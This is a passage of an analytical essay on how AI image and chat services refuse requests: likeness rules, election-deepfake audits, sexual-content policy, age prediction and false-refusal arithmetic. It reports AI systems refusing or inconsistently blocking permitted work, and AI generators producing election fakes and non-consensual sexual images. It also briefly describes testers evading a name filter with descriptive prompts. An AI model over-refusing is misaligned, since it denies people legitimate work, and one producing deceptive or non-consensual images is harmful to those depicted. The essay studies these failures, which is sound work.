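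This is a good reason to keep some vague words, but it holds only if whoever applies the standard considers the context and does so consistently. Courts publish their decisions, so a vague statute gradually becomes clearer, whereas a chatbot's refusal leaves no public precedent. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses its title phrase to describe a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the deliberation and argument people usually use to resolve such questions. The user sees the outcome but not which meaning the model chose.

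Legal practice also suggests some remedies, two of which *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests. One instructs the model in how to interpret rules, much as established principles guide judges, and the other rewrites a rule repeatedly until it produces more consistent readings. Both showed initial promise. A provider could also publish worked examples under each broad rule, showing, for instance, that it permits an image of a bloodstained surgeon but prohibits one of a dismembered surgeon. This would keep the rule flexible and give users much of the notice they lack about what it prohibits.

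The last objection is that a refusal is not a penalty. A company that declines to draw a picture takes nothing away from the user, who can ask for something else or go to a competitor. This seems right for a single refusal with no further consequences, so the case for explaining such refusals has to rest on other grounds.

Users who are suspended or banned can lose money as well as access. Midjourney threatens people who try to break its rules in the image editor with "suspension or banning without refund", and the OpenAI customer who waited five months could not use the account during that time. Where the provider counts refusals towards a suspension, each refusal brings the user closer to a penalty, even if it has no immediate effect. The fair-notice argument therefore applies to the tenth blocked version of the skull painting, which closed the account, and to the nine before it, because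 each of them used up a chance that the user did not know was limited.

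## Requests for the likeness of a real person

A likeness is a recognisable depiction of a real person's face, body or voice. A request for one can also affect the person depicted, who usually doesn't know about it and may dislike the result. Providers therefore restrict likenesses, but they seldom explain why.

A rule against depicting real people might be meant to let them decide whether anyone may depict them. It might also be meant to protect reputations, the commercial value of a famous face, or voters who could mistake a fabricated scene for a real one. A photorealistic picture of a candidate taking a bribe conflicts with most of these aims. Less extreme requests conflict with some of the aims but not others, as some invented examples show.

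| Request | Consent | Reputation | Commercial control | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flattering oil painting of the president, without permission | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| An actor's face in a toothpaste advertisement, without permission | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| A realistic picture of a neighbour drunk at work | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| A candidate's request for a realistic picture of a huge crowd at her own half-empty rally | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
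| A realistic election worker, resembling nobody, shredding ballots | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

The ballot picture contains nobody's likeness, so a likeness rule cannot stop it, even if it misleads many voters. A provider that wants one likeness filter to serve all these aims has to refuse every request that conflicts with any of them, including the one for the oil painting.

### The ban on public figures

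OpenAI at first used technical measures intended to prevent its DALL-E models, which reached the public with DALL-E 2 in 2022, from producing any picture of a public figure. *Can I generate photos of people through DALL∙E?*, a help page from the University of Hong Kong, reports that a request for "Cristiano Ronaldo" failed, while "a face of a footballer" produced somebody who does not exist.

A blocklist of names was not enough to enforce the ban in DALL-E 3, because a picture can show a public figure whom the prompt never named. OpenAI found that an early version sometimes drew a public figure in response to "a famous pop-star". ChatGPT also replaced Kim Jong-un's name with "a political leader" in a prompt for him playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach, and prompts rewritten this way could still produce a public figure. OpenAI therefore added the classifier that checks finished pictures.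 In a test with 500 synthetic prompts for public figures, 2.5% of the early version's pictures showed one, and none of the launch version's did.

OpenAI's ban on all pictures of real people was in place during the 2024 American presidential campaign. OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before Election Day, ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL-E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. The company did not say how many of these were attempts at deception and how many were jokes or illustrations for homework, and it did not need to find out, because the ban covered them all. The estimate also counts requests rather than users, so one persistent user could account for dozens. It is a good guide to how many requests the ban affected, but it is almost no help in judging how much deception the ban prevented.

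### Three generators during the 2024 campaign

Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, tested how such rules worked on material from the news. They collected headlines about eight politicians from 31 news sites of high and low quality. Some headlines were synthetic, with one politician's name substituted for another's. A language model turned 200 headlines into prompts for photographs, then reworded each prompt once. Every week from August 4 to November 30, the researchers sent all 400 prompts to DALL-E 3, to a model from Stability AI, and to the art service StarryAI.

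OpenAI blocked 17.0% of its 7,200 requests, Stability AI 14.8% and StarryAI none. But OpenAI rewrote the prompts it did not block, and only about 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. For instance, "Tim Walz" became "a Caucasian male politician". So even users whose requests were not blocked would hardly ever have got a picture of the candidate they wanted from OpenAI.

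Stability AI blocked almost no prompts until late October, two weeks before the election, when its blocking rate jumped to about 64%. The extra blocking stopped two weeks after the election. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's policy to explain this. During the increase, Stability AI blocked 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other politicians. A user who had made pictures of Harris all summer would suddenly have started getting refusals.

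OpenAI's rate was steadier, mostly between 15% and 20%, but its decisions on individual prompts were inconsistent. When it blocked one wording of a prompt, it blocked the other wording only 25% of the time, compared with 96% for Stability AI. Only three prompts failed every week across all the platforms. One was for an image of Harris staging a coup against Biden, based on a headline from the conservative site Newsmax. Another was based on a *New York Post* story in which a Pennsylvania Democrat accused Governor Josh Shapiro of sexism and of covering up sexual harassment. Although the accusation was news, any "photograph" of it would have been fabricated.

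The researchers used the companies' developer interfaces, so their figures leave out any refusals that ChatGPT itself would have made. Every prompt also began with the words "a photograph", so the audit didn't test how the three services treated requests for cartoons.

### The opt-out of 2025

In March 2025, with the image generator built into GPT-4o, OpenAI stopped blocking pictures of adults just for showing a public figure. It still blocked photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and pictures of anyone that broke its content rules, such as those on violence, hate and erotica. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI cited the value of "educational, historical, satirical and political speech" as its reason for the change.

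The company's head of model behaviour defended the change in an essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, arguing that OpenAI should not decide who is "important enough" to deserve protection and that an opt-out list leaves that decision to the people concerned. The essay also argues that people who set such rules notice possible harms more readily than the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents, because nobody sees those.

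Both arguments have some force, but an opt-out list only protects people who know about it. In a commentary, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a large number of AI-generated depictions of public figures and remarked that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. Politicians who wanted to opt out would also have to do so separately with every other company that offers a list.

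The opt-out list also conflicts with the reason for the change. A president who opted out would block satirical cartoons as well as convincing fakes, so satirists could lose the subjects they most want to draw.

By July 2025, OpenAI addressed the opt-out form to public figures and protected private people with a rule against editing pictures of any real person without their explicit consent. This division is reasonable because an image model has usually learned the faces of famous people but needs a photograph to depict anyone else.

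### Sora 2 and October 2025

OpenAI took a stricter approach to video. On September 30, 2025, it launched the video model Sora 2 and an app of the same name, which let people record their own face and voice for use in videos. OpenAI first called these recordings cameos and later characters. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), only the person recorded could decide who used their character, and they could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video containing the character, including other people's drafts. OpenAI tried to block videos of all public figures who had not recorded themselves. Sora therefore protected living celebrities by default, while ChatGPT required them to opt out if they didn't want to appear in its still images.

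When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI also restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person and all video uploads, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. It had set a similar limit on the first Sora, telling a US senator in December 2024 that only a small group of users could upload pictures of real people.

These precautions did not cover the dead. People had used Sora to recreate deceased celebrities, including the children's television host Fred Rogers, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the actor Robin Williams (MPR News, 2025). Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice complained about videos of her father, and OpenAI paused all depictions of him (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, October 17, 2025).

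Performers objected too. After the actor Bryan Cranston raised the matter with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, its president, Sean Astin, warned of "massive misappropriation" of actors' identities. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI answered that all "artists, performers, and individuals" would have the right to decide whether and how anyone could simulate them.

Within three weeks, Sora went from allowing almost anything to refusing requests for characters, dead celebrities and much else, and many users complained. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) dates the decision to discontinue the app to March 23, 2026, the same day OpenAI published its account of Sora's safeguards. The app closed on April 26. The article mentions how much computing power Sora used relative to its revenue, but does not connect the closure with likenesses.

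### The rule today, and two others

OpenAI's current usage policy prohibits using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A picture breaks this rule only if the person has not consented and the result could pass for real. An oil painting of the president is therefore acceptable. Separate bans on defamation, harassment, impersonation and election interference cover some other cases. The policy has no specific ban on using a famous face in an advertisement, so a drawing of a celebrity recommending toothpaste seems to break none of its rules if nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

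The word "could" is vague because OpenAI does not say which viewer it has in mind. Almost any realistic picture could mislead someone who scrolls past it without reading the caption, but hardly any could mislead someone who checks its source.

Other providers set different limits. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which Midjourney tells users not to generate images "to spread misinformation or disinformation", so whether an image is allowed depends on the user's purpose. Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, forbids users to take someone's name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts".

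Suppose a satirical magazine wants a photorealistic picture of a president asleep at a summit. OpenAI's rule forbids it because the picture could pass for real. Midjourney's clause allows it as long as the magazine does not mean to deceive anyone. Under Character.AI's rule, the answer depends on whether satire is a permissible context, which the clause does not specify.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would make images "cartoonified" instead of photorealistic if they contained election interference or might discourage people from voting. Users could still make illustrations and social commentary. In *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) considered this an interesting compromise but a weak safeguard. The article includes a ChatGPT picture of someone destroying ballots.

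Other tests that month had similar results. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator produced false images about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) describe how the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, repeated its spring tests on six image generators and found real improvement at only one company. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's new image generator also produced fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders.

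These tests leave out acceptable requests, but they suggest that OpenAI's problem with likenesses has changed. In 2024 the company refused nearly every request for a picture of a candidate, harmless or not, and it now produces many pictures that its own policy forbids.

### Hard cases

OpenAI's current rule allows satire of a head of state if it looks like satire. A caricature of Kim Jong-un with a ukulele is allowed because no one could mistake it for a real image. In 2023, DALL-E 3 would have drawn an anonymous politician instead, which would have removed the joke. The current rule still forbids photorealistic satire without consent, even though some parody works by looking real for a moment.

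Satire about religion may be harder to generate. In its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI grouped "religious satire" with fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in a mixed category of content to protect against. The system blocked 23.9% of the prompts in that category. OpenAI's usage policy does not ban religious satire, so a cartoonist who had read it carefully would have no reason to expect a refusal.

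Because the dead cannot consent, the current rule, read literally, would prohibit every picture of Abraham Lincoln that could pass for a photograph. OpenAI probably does not intend this. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025), the company spoke of "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures and let their estates opt them out of Sora's cameos. But that policy was for Sora, which no longer exists.

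An estate's wishes are also an imperfect substitute for consent. Heirs may care about the dead person's dignity, licensing fees, or both. The pause on King's likeness applied to everyone, so a teacher who wanted to show a class what the March on Washington looked like lost the use of it along with the people who had mocked him. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* reports that Sora also began to block videos of Michael Jackson.

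That block can also affect people who share a celebrity's name. An accountant called Michael Jackson might ask for a cartoon of himself for his retirement party. He has consented, nobody will mistake a cartoon for a photograph, and no written rule forbids it. A filter that matches names would still refuse him, while one that detects the singer's face would allow the request, though he might then receive a picture of the singer. Software that handles names as strings of letters also fails to catch some names. In the audit by Greene and colleagues, most of the politicians' names that remained after OpenAI's rewriting did so because the system had treated "Vance" as a first name and written "a man named Vance".

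A user could request a lookalike of a politician by describing their hair, tie and gestures without naming them. If people recognise the person, the result is still a likeness, and OpenAI's rule applies to it. Outside testers obtained pictures of known public figures from DALL-E 3 in this way, by using suggestive key words. An output classifier can catch such pictures, but it cannot distinguish a disguised request from a coincidence. Someone who asks for "a famous pop-star" with nobody in mind may therefore have a picture blocked because the model happened to draw a real person.

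The user's own photograph ought to be the easiest case, because the person depicted is the one asking. In *Introducing 4o image generation*, Willison describes uploading a selfie when the GPT-4o generator came out and asking ChatGPT to add a bear. It added the bear and kept him clearly recognizable, but garbled his T-shirt and gave him an extra earphone.

The provider cannot verify who is uploading a photograph. For pictures of friends and family, Sora eventually relied on the user's word that everyone shown had agreed. A request to edit a selfie can also be refused for reasons unrelated to consent. At the launch of the GPT-4o generator, OpenAI did not allow edits to photorealistic pictures of children, and it tuned its classifier to label borderline faces as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the children, but about one in five of its "child" labels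 was wrong, so an adult with a young face could be unable to edit her own picture. More than a quarter of the test images showed children, and a larger share of the "child" labels would be wrong if children made up a smaller share of uploads.

A likeness rule would matter for a public-domain character only if the user wanted the character to have a particular actor's face, such as Bela Lugosi's for Dracula. Yet by its second week Sora refused requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. When a reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app showed a warning about "similarity to third-party content", according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*. The wording suggests a filter for copyright or trademarks. Mickey Mouse is difficult to filter correctly because anyone in the United States can use the 1928 version, but not some later ones. Bram Stoker's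 Dracula, from a novel of 1897, doesn't present that difficulty.

### Laws that favour refusal

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not require image generators to refuse prompts, but for a company that also runs a feed, as OpenAI did with Sora, refusing a prompt is easier than removing the image later. The Act does not cover images that aren't intimate, such as one of a president with a ukulele, so it is no reason to refuse them.

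The older right of publicity reaches further. In many American states it lets people control the commercial use of their identity, and in some it continues after death. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extends liability to people who offer tools whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. A general image generator is probably not such a tool, but a cautious lawyer might not want to test that. In May 2024 OpenAI endorsed a Senate bill against deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates in political advertising. The bill included exceptions to protect free speech.

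These laws encourage providers to refuse, because the person depicted may sue if a provider generates the wrong picture, whereas a wrong refusal mainly affects the user.

### The depicted person and the user

The case for letting people refuse depiction is that the person in a convincing fake may lose a job or an election and cannot recall the copies, while a user whose request is refused only goes without a picture. Exposing the fake afterwards is an unreliable remedy. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Performers also object that free imitations compete with the work they sell.

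Users have the strongest case for depicting a real person without permission when that person holds power. Newspapers in free countries print caricatures of ministers without asking them, and a minister who could veto caricatures would presumably block the unflattering ones first. The option of using another generator does little to justify a refusal. If StarryAI will draw a candidate that OpenAI won't, OpenAI's refusal does little to protect the candidate, even though it barely inconveniences the user.

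Separating commentary from false evidence resolves much of this conflict. A satirist needs the audience to recognise the president but rarely needs it to believe the scene happened. A painter posting on OpenAI's forum as tong-118 proposed a similar distinction, asking that traditional fine art and photorealistic images of public figures be treated differently. As written, OpenAI's current rule already grants most of this. Turning a risky photograph into a cartoon also seems better than refusing the request, because the user can still make their point and the public figure avoids the worst of the risk.

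The distinction helps reporters less, because they would often want a realistic reconstruction. But readers might mistake a realistic picture of an event that no camera recorded for evidence, and a drawing can illustrate the story instead.

Private people need protection from more than images that could pass as real. A cartoon of a classmate can humiliate her even though nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Only OpenAI's ban on harassment applies to such a cartoon, and a single drawing of an unknown girl gives a filter very little evidence of harassment.

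## Requests for sexual content

A fake nude of a classmate would hurt her more than any cartoon, and a provider hardly needs to justify refusing to make such an image. But the filters that block these images also block requests that involve no real person. OpenAI's system labelled one developer's rejected picture "sexual", which could have meant pornography or a nude classical statue.

### What the word covers

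"Sexual content" covers at least six kinds of material, and both the law and the companies distinguish between them. The legal column below covers US law.

| Material | Legal position | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual material involving minors | Making or sharing images is a serious crime | Bans it in every form |
| Sexual images of real adults without their consent | Publishing them is a crime | Bans them |
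| Pornographic images of invented adults | Mostly legal, within obscenity law | Left them out even of its planned "adult mode" |
| Written erotica about adults | Mostly legal, within obscenity law | Allows it in some contexts |
| Artistic nudity | Legal | Publishes no specific ban |
| Medical and educational material | Legal | Allows it |

OpenAI bans drawings and stories that sexualise children, regardless of how countries differ over them. On its page about child exploitation, OpenAI prohibits child sexual abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated", as well as grooming and anything else that sexualises a person under 18. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting such material.

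OpenAI's February 2025 *Model Spec* classed only sexual content involving minors as prohibited, according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The ban extended to translations, summaries and other transformations of material the user supplies, though OpenAI allowed these for erotica about adults. Read literally, the ban might also stop a lawyer from having a child victim's statement translated.

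For real adults, consent makes the difference, and OpenAI bans "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content".

The law leaves companies mostly free to decide about everything else, and their rules differ. Midjourney's "Safe For Work" rule excludes pornography and probably most nudes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a more permissive approach in 2025 with a "companion mode" for its chatbot Grok. One of the characters is a highly sexualised anime persona called Ani, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*.

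### OpenAI's rule on erotica

OpenAI has changed its position on erotica more than once. The first *Model Spec* (May 2024) restricted content unsuitable for a professional setting, which could include erotica, extreme gore and slurs. Brown (2024) pointed to a passage in which OpenAI said it was exploring whether to allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts". The February 2025 version, which Slashdot quotes, barred the model from generating erotica except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate".

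The word "creative" makes the exception unclear. Erotica is creative writing, so if every creative context counts, the exception cancels the rule. If only some count, "appropriate" has to separate them, and it gives a novelist no more guidance than "disturbing" gives a painter. The same sentence can therefore support both an author's expectation of a sex scene and a model's refusal to write one.

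In practice, OpenAI seems to have stayed closer to the old rule. Eight months after the exception appeared, Fortune (2025) still described the company as having largely banned mature content for three years. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one user reported that ChatGPT had said explicit content would never be allowed again, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just announced the opposite. ChatGPT's statement was poor evidence of OpenAI's plans, since chatbots describe even their own refusals badly. The user also asked what ChatGPT counted as erotica, which was a fair question.

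### A nude, a diagram, a love scene and a swimsuit

Suppose an art student asks for a reclining nude in the style of Titian. Midjourney's rule probably excludes it, because few people would want even Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, which hangs in a public museum, on their screen at the office. OpenAI has no published ban that clearly applies, but its filter may still block the picture, because a classifier that looks for racy images responds to bare skin and pose, which are much the same in a Titian nude and a men's magazine photo.

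OpenAI does not count harmless nudes separately in the test results for its image filters, so the results don't show how often the filters block them. To measure this, an auditor could repeatedly request famous nudes and clothed portraits by the same painters, then compare how often the system blocks each group.

An image filter may block a diagram that teaches women to check their breasts for lumps, even though the diagram is medical and the 2025 rule made an exception for scientific contexts. ChatGPT will discuss sexual health and sex education, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), but a written explanation doesn't have to pass an image filter. A filter that receives only the finished picture has to classify a hand on a bare breast without the request that explains it. OpenAI's newer checks also take in the request,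 so they should do better. A mistaken refusal here would also do more harm than usual, since a woman who can't get the diagram might skip the examination.

When a novelist asks for a love scene, the model may write the kiss and then cut to the next morning. This declines part of the request without saying so, and it looks like a choice of style. The characters' ages can matter more than how explicit the scene is. If the lovers are seventeen, OpenAI's ban on sexualising minors applies, although some published novels for teenagers contain such scenes. If the novelist gives no ages and the lovers meet at school, the model has to guess whether they are adults.

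An image generator has to compare the uploaded photograph with the requested change. Hardly anyone would call an ordinary swimsuit photograph sexual, so a man who wants the horizon straightened in a beach photograph of his wife should have no difficulty, although a filter may score her as racier than it would score him in his trunks. If he uploads a colleague's staff portrait and asks to see her in a bikini, the result could look almost the same as the beach photograph, but it is wrong because he changed her picture that way without asking her. A filter that scores only the result will tend to block both pictures or allow both.

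### Grok and the case for strict refusal

xAI's chatbot showed what can happen when a generator accepts requests like the one about the colleague. People used Grok to make fabricated sexual images of real people, including children, and xAI drew condemnation around the world, as AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) recounts. xAI then issued a safety patch. Even so, users could still create sexualised images of people who had not consented, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

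There is a strong case for image generators to refuse, early and without exceptions, to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. The people pictured had no say in whether the images were made. The Take It Down Act applies only after someone publishes an image, and a picture of someone in a bikini probably doesn't count as "intimate" under it. Refusing prevents harm that the law can only try to limit later. Some honest users lose out, such as a shop that wants to show its swimwear on a model who has agreed, but the shop can hire a photographer.

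The same reasoning does not apply to a story about two invented adults, because the story has no such victim. But Axios reports that the Grok affair also alarmed OpenAI's investors while the company was planning written erotica.

### ChatGPT's "adult mode"

In August 2025 Altman told a podcaster he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, one of several things that might have increased revenue. A month later, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) set out a principle of treating adult users like adults, giving them as much freedom as possible without causing harm or limiting anyone else's freedom. For sexual content, Altman gave the mild example that ChatGPT should not flirt much by default but should flirt with adults who ask for it.

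In October Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Businessman Mark Cuban objected that OpenAI could not keep minors out and that nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots might be. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had already opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

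OpenAI's own advisers also objected. The company had introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing hours before Altman's announcement. When OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, they unanimously objected that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to get access. One of them, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that OpenAI told the council it would go ahead anyway. Employees worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and users giving up real relationships.

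The plan covered only text, and a spokesperson described the output as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Even that was hard to build. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and engineers could not remove that refusal without risking related ones. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which proved difficult to filter out, as The Next Web reports.

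OpenAI missed the December date, then postponed the launch again on March 9, 2026, to work on features that mattered to more users. It said it still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Futurism. On March 25 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Some investors had asked why it should risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI had pressed on after hearing the council's warning about attachment in January, so the investors or the engineering problems probably did more to change its mind. In September A Crítica reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT could still refuse explicit requests.

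### Age prediction

In January 2026, OpenAI began a general rollout of the system meant to tell adults from minors. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and their stated age. It may also consider the general topics they discuss. If the estimate indicates that the user may be under 18, or is inconclusive, ChatGPT applies stricter rules, even to someone who gave an adult date of birth.

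Since August 2026 the stricter version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. It excludes romantic and sexual role play and limits gore and some other sensitive material. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the model should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. A novelist the system mistakes for a sixteen-year-old could lose help with a love scene. She might also lose help with a fictional suicide, which Altman had said ChatGPT should write for an adult but not for a teenager.

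An adult in this position keeps her account and can try to prove her age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting her age.

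In January OpenAI promised that adults misjudged as teenagers would "always have a fast, simple way" to verify their age. But its current help page says that only adults moved into the teen version by an updated prediction can verify at any time, while others have to check whether their account is eligible. On phones, a fault has made the "Verify age" option appear for people who cannot use it.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adults whom ChatGPT had placed in its teen version. Several objected less to the extra step than to handing over more personal data to correct somebody else's mistake. One wrote that they would cancel their subscription if asked for a selfie. These individual complaints don't establish how many adults the system misjudges.

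The error rates reported in the press mostly concern the opposite mistake, classifying minors as adults. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system at one point did this to about 12% of minors, which would be 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-age users each week. The Next Web gives an overall error rate of about 10%, without separating adults from minors. OpenAI answered that its system performs in line with industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

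The missing figure for refusals is the share of adults the system mistakes for minors. Even a low rate could affect many people, because most users are presumably adults. In a hypothetical group of 900 adults and 100 minors, a system that misses 12% of the minors would put the other 88 in the teen version. If it also mistook 5% of the adults for minors, 45 adults would join them and make up about a third of the people there. As with any threshold, catching more minors would mean misjudging more adults.

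An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can get the ordinary version back by proving her age. She still doesn't get the erotica that Altman announced, because OpenAI introduced the age check but dropped the adult content that was supposed to come with it. Minors would have needed protection anyway, but the arrangement is a poor one for misjudged adults.

### Should adults decide for themselves?

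Written erotica is generally legal, and if an adult asks for it and it harms nobody else, a software company has no obvious claim to decide for that adult. An online essay, *OpenAI’s NSFW policy*, adds that people have been sexting with ChatGPT anyway and ignoring the warnings. If so, OpenAI is partly choosing whether users get erotica under clear rules or through luck and persistence.

Altman's comparison with R-rated films only partly supports this. A ratings board watches a film before its release, but nobody has checked the scene a chatbot writes, which is tailored to one person and can continue for hours. Among the objections to erotica, the comparison best fits the one about minors, since cinemas also have to keep children out.

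That objection is about access, and better proof of age would resolve much of it. The hours when someone is online are weak evidence that they are old enough for erotica, but OpenAI already uses Persona, so it could require an identity document only from people who want erotica. Some adults would resent this, but they would be giving up some privacy for an optional extra, whereas an adult misjudged as a minor has to give it up to regain access she already had. Teenagers could still borrow a verified account, so the check would reduce the problem without ending it.

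Dependence is harder to deal with, because people become attached to chatbots even without explicit content. Nolan reports that when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in 2025, some users mourned lost friendships and romances, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it. In a counselling firm's survey of 1,012 American adults, nearly one in three said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Axios cites a Brigham Young University finding that about one in five had used AI to simulate a romantic partner. Both figures depend heavily on how people understood the question, but if either is roughly right, refusing to write sex scenes would not prevent most of this attachment.

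Explicit content might still make attachment stronger or harder to give up. The council's unanimous warning deserves weight as expert judgement, but the effect still needs to be measured, and OpenAI's promised research would be the way to do that. Because the worry applies mainly to a chatbot that plays the user's lover for months, it is a reason to limit that kind of role play but a poor reason to refuse a novelist's request for one chapter.

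The objection on behalf of third parties is decisive where it applies. An adult's freedom to enjoy erotica does not include using somebody else's body, so the objection on behalf of the colleague in the staff portrait should prevail over any user's request, whether or not the user is verified. An erotic story that names her is a less clear case, but it could humiliate her at work just as badly. The objection does not apply to invented adults, and neither does the main lesson of the Grok affair.

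Refusals by ChatGPT also send people to other services. A futurist Axios interviewed expects smaller, "less corporatized" companies to take over the market for AI erotica. An adult whom ChatGPT refuses therefore loses little. A fifteen-year-old can look for those services too, and a little-known company has less of a reputation to lose by letting him in.

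## When a refusal is a mistake

Some refusals are mistakes even by the provider's own standard. When Midjourney refuses a request for a nude, however, it has probably applied its rule correctly, though the user may find the rule prudish. Complaints often mix these two kinds of refusal, although they need different remedies.

A false refusal happens when the system misapplies a rule, as when Midjourney rejected the kitchen scene with a cutting board. Refusals are inconsistent when similar requests get different answers, as when Copilot drew one superhero wedding and blocked another. A rule can also be too strict. Midjourney lists blood as gore, so a filter that blocks the painting of the army surgeon is working as intended, and a more accurate filter would only enforce the bad rule more reliably.

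When Copilot draws one superhero wedding and refuses to draw another, one of those decisions is a mistake, whether or not its rules allow such pictures. A user can tell this without seeing the rule, which helps when the rule is unpublished. But the mistake may be the picture Copilot drew, so a complaint about the inconsistency can end with both pictures blocked.

### Two error rates

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. It can be very different from the share of mistaken blocks, which is the share of blocked requests that were harmless.

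Suppose users send a million prompts, and 1% of them, or 10,000, break the rules. At one threshold, the filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless prompts. Raising the threshold lowers those rates to 80% and 0.2%.

| Invented example, per million prompts | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Violations that get through | 500 | 2,000 |
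| Harmless prompts blocked | 19,800 | 1,980 |
| False refusal rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Share of blocks that are mistaken | 68% | 20% |

At the lower threshold, the provider could truthfully report that it refuses only one harmless prompt in fifty, even though two blocks in three are mistaken. Harmless prompts outnumber violations by 99 to one, so 2% of them is about twice as many as all the violations together.

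If *v* is the share of prompts that violate the rules, *c* the share of violations caught and *f* the false refusal rate, the share of mistaken blocks is

*m* = (1 − *v*)*f* ÷ [(1 − *v*)*f* + *vc*]

Suppose a filter refuses 95% of prompts that break the rules (*c*) and 2% of prompts that don't (*f*). The share of its refusals that are mistakes (*m*) is about 95% if one prompt in a thousand breaks the rules, 16% if one in ten does, and 2% if half do. A filter can therefore do very well in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, even if most of its refusals in actual use are mistakes. At the error rates OpenAI measured for DALL-E 3's racy-image classifier, about 92% of the images it flagged would be harmless if 1% of images were racy.

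Small error rates also add up for each user. If mistakes were random, someone who sent 100 harmless prompts would have an 87% chance of at least one block at the lower threshold and an 18% chance at the higher one. Real mistakes cluster around certain subjects, so someone who paints skulls will be wrongly blocked far more often than one who paints kittens.

Outsiders cannot calculate what share of a real service's blocks are mistaken, because they don't know how many of its users' prompts break the rules. Researchers instead measure the false refusal rate on prompts they choose themselves.

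### Over-refusal in image generators

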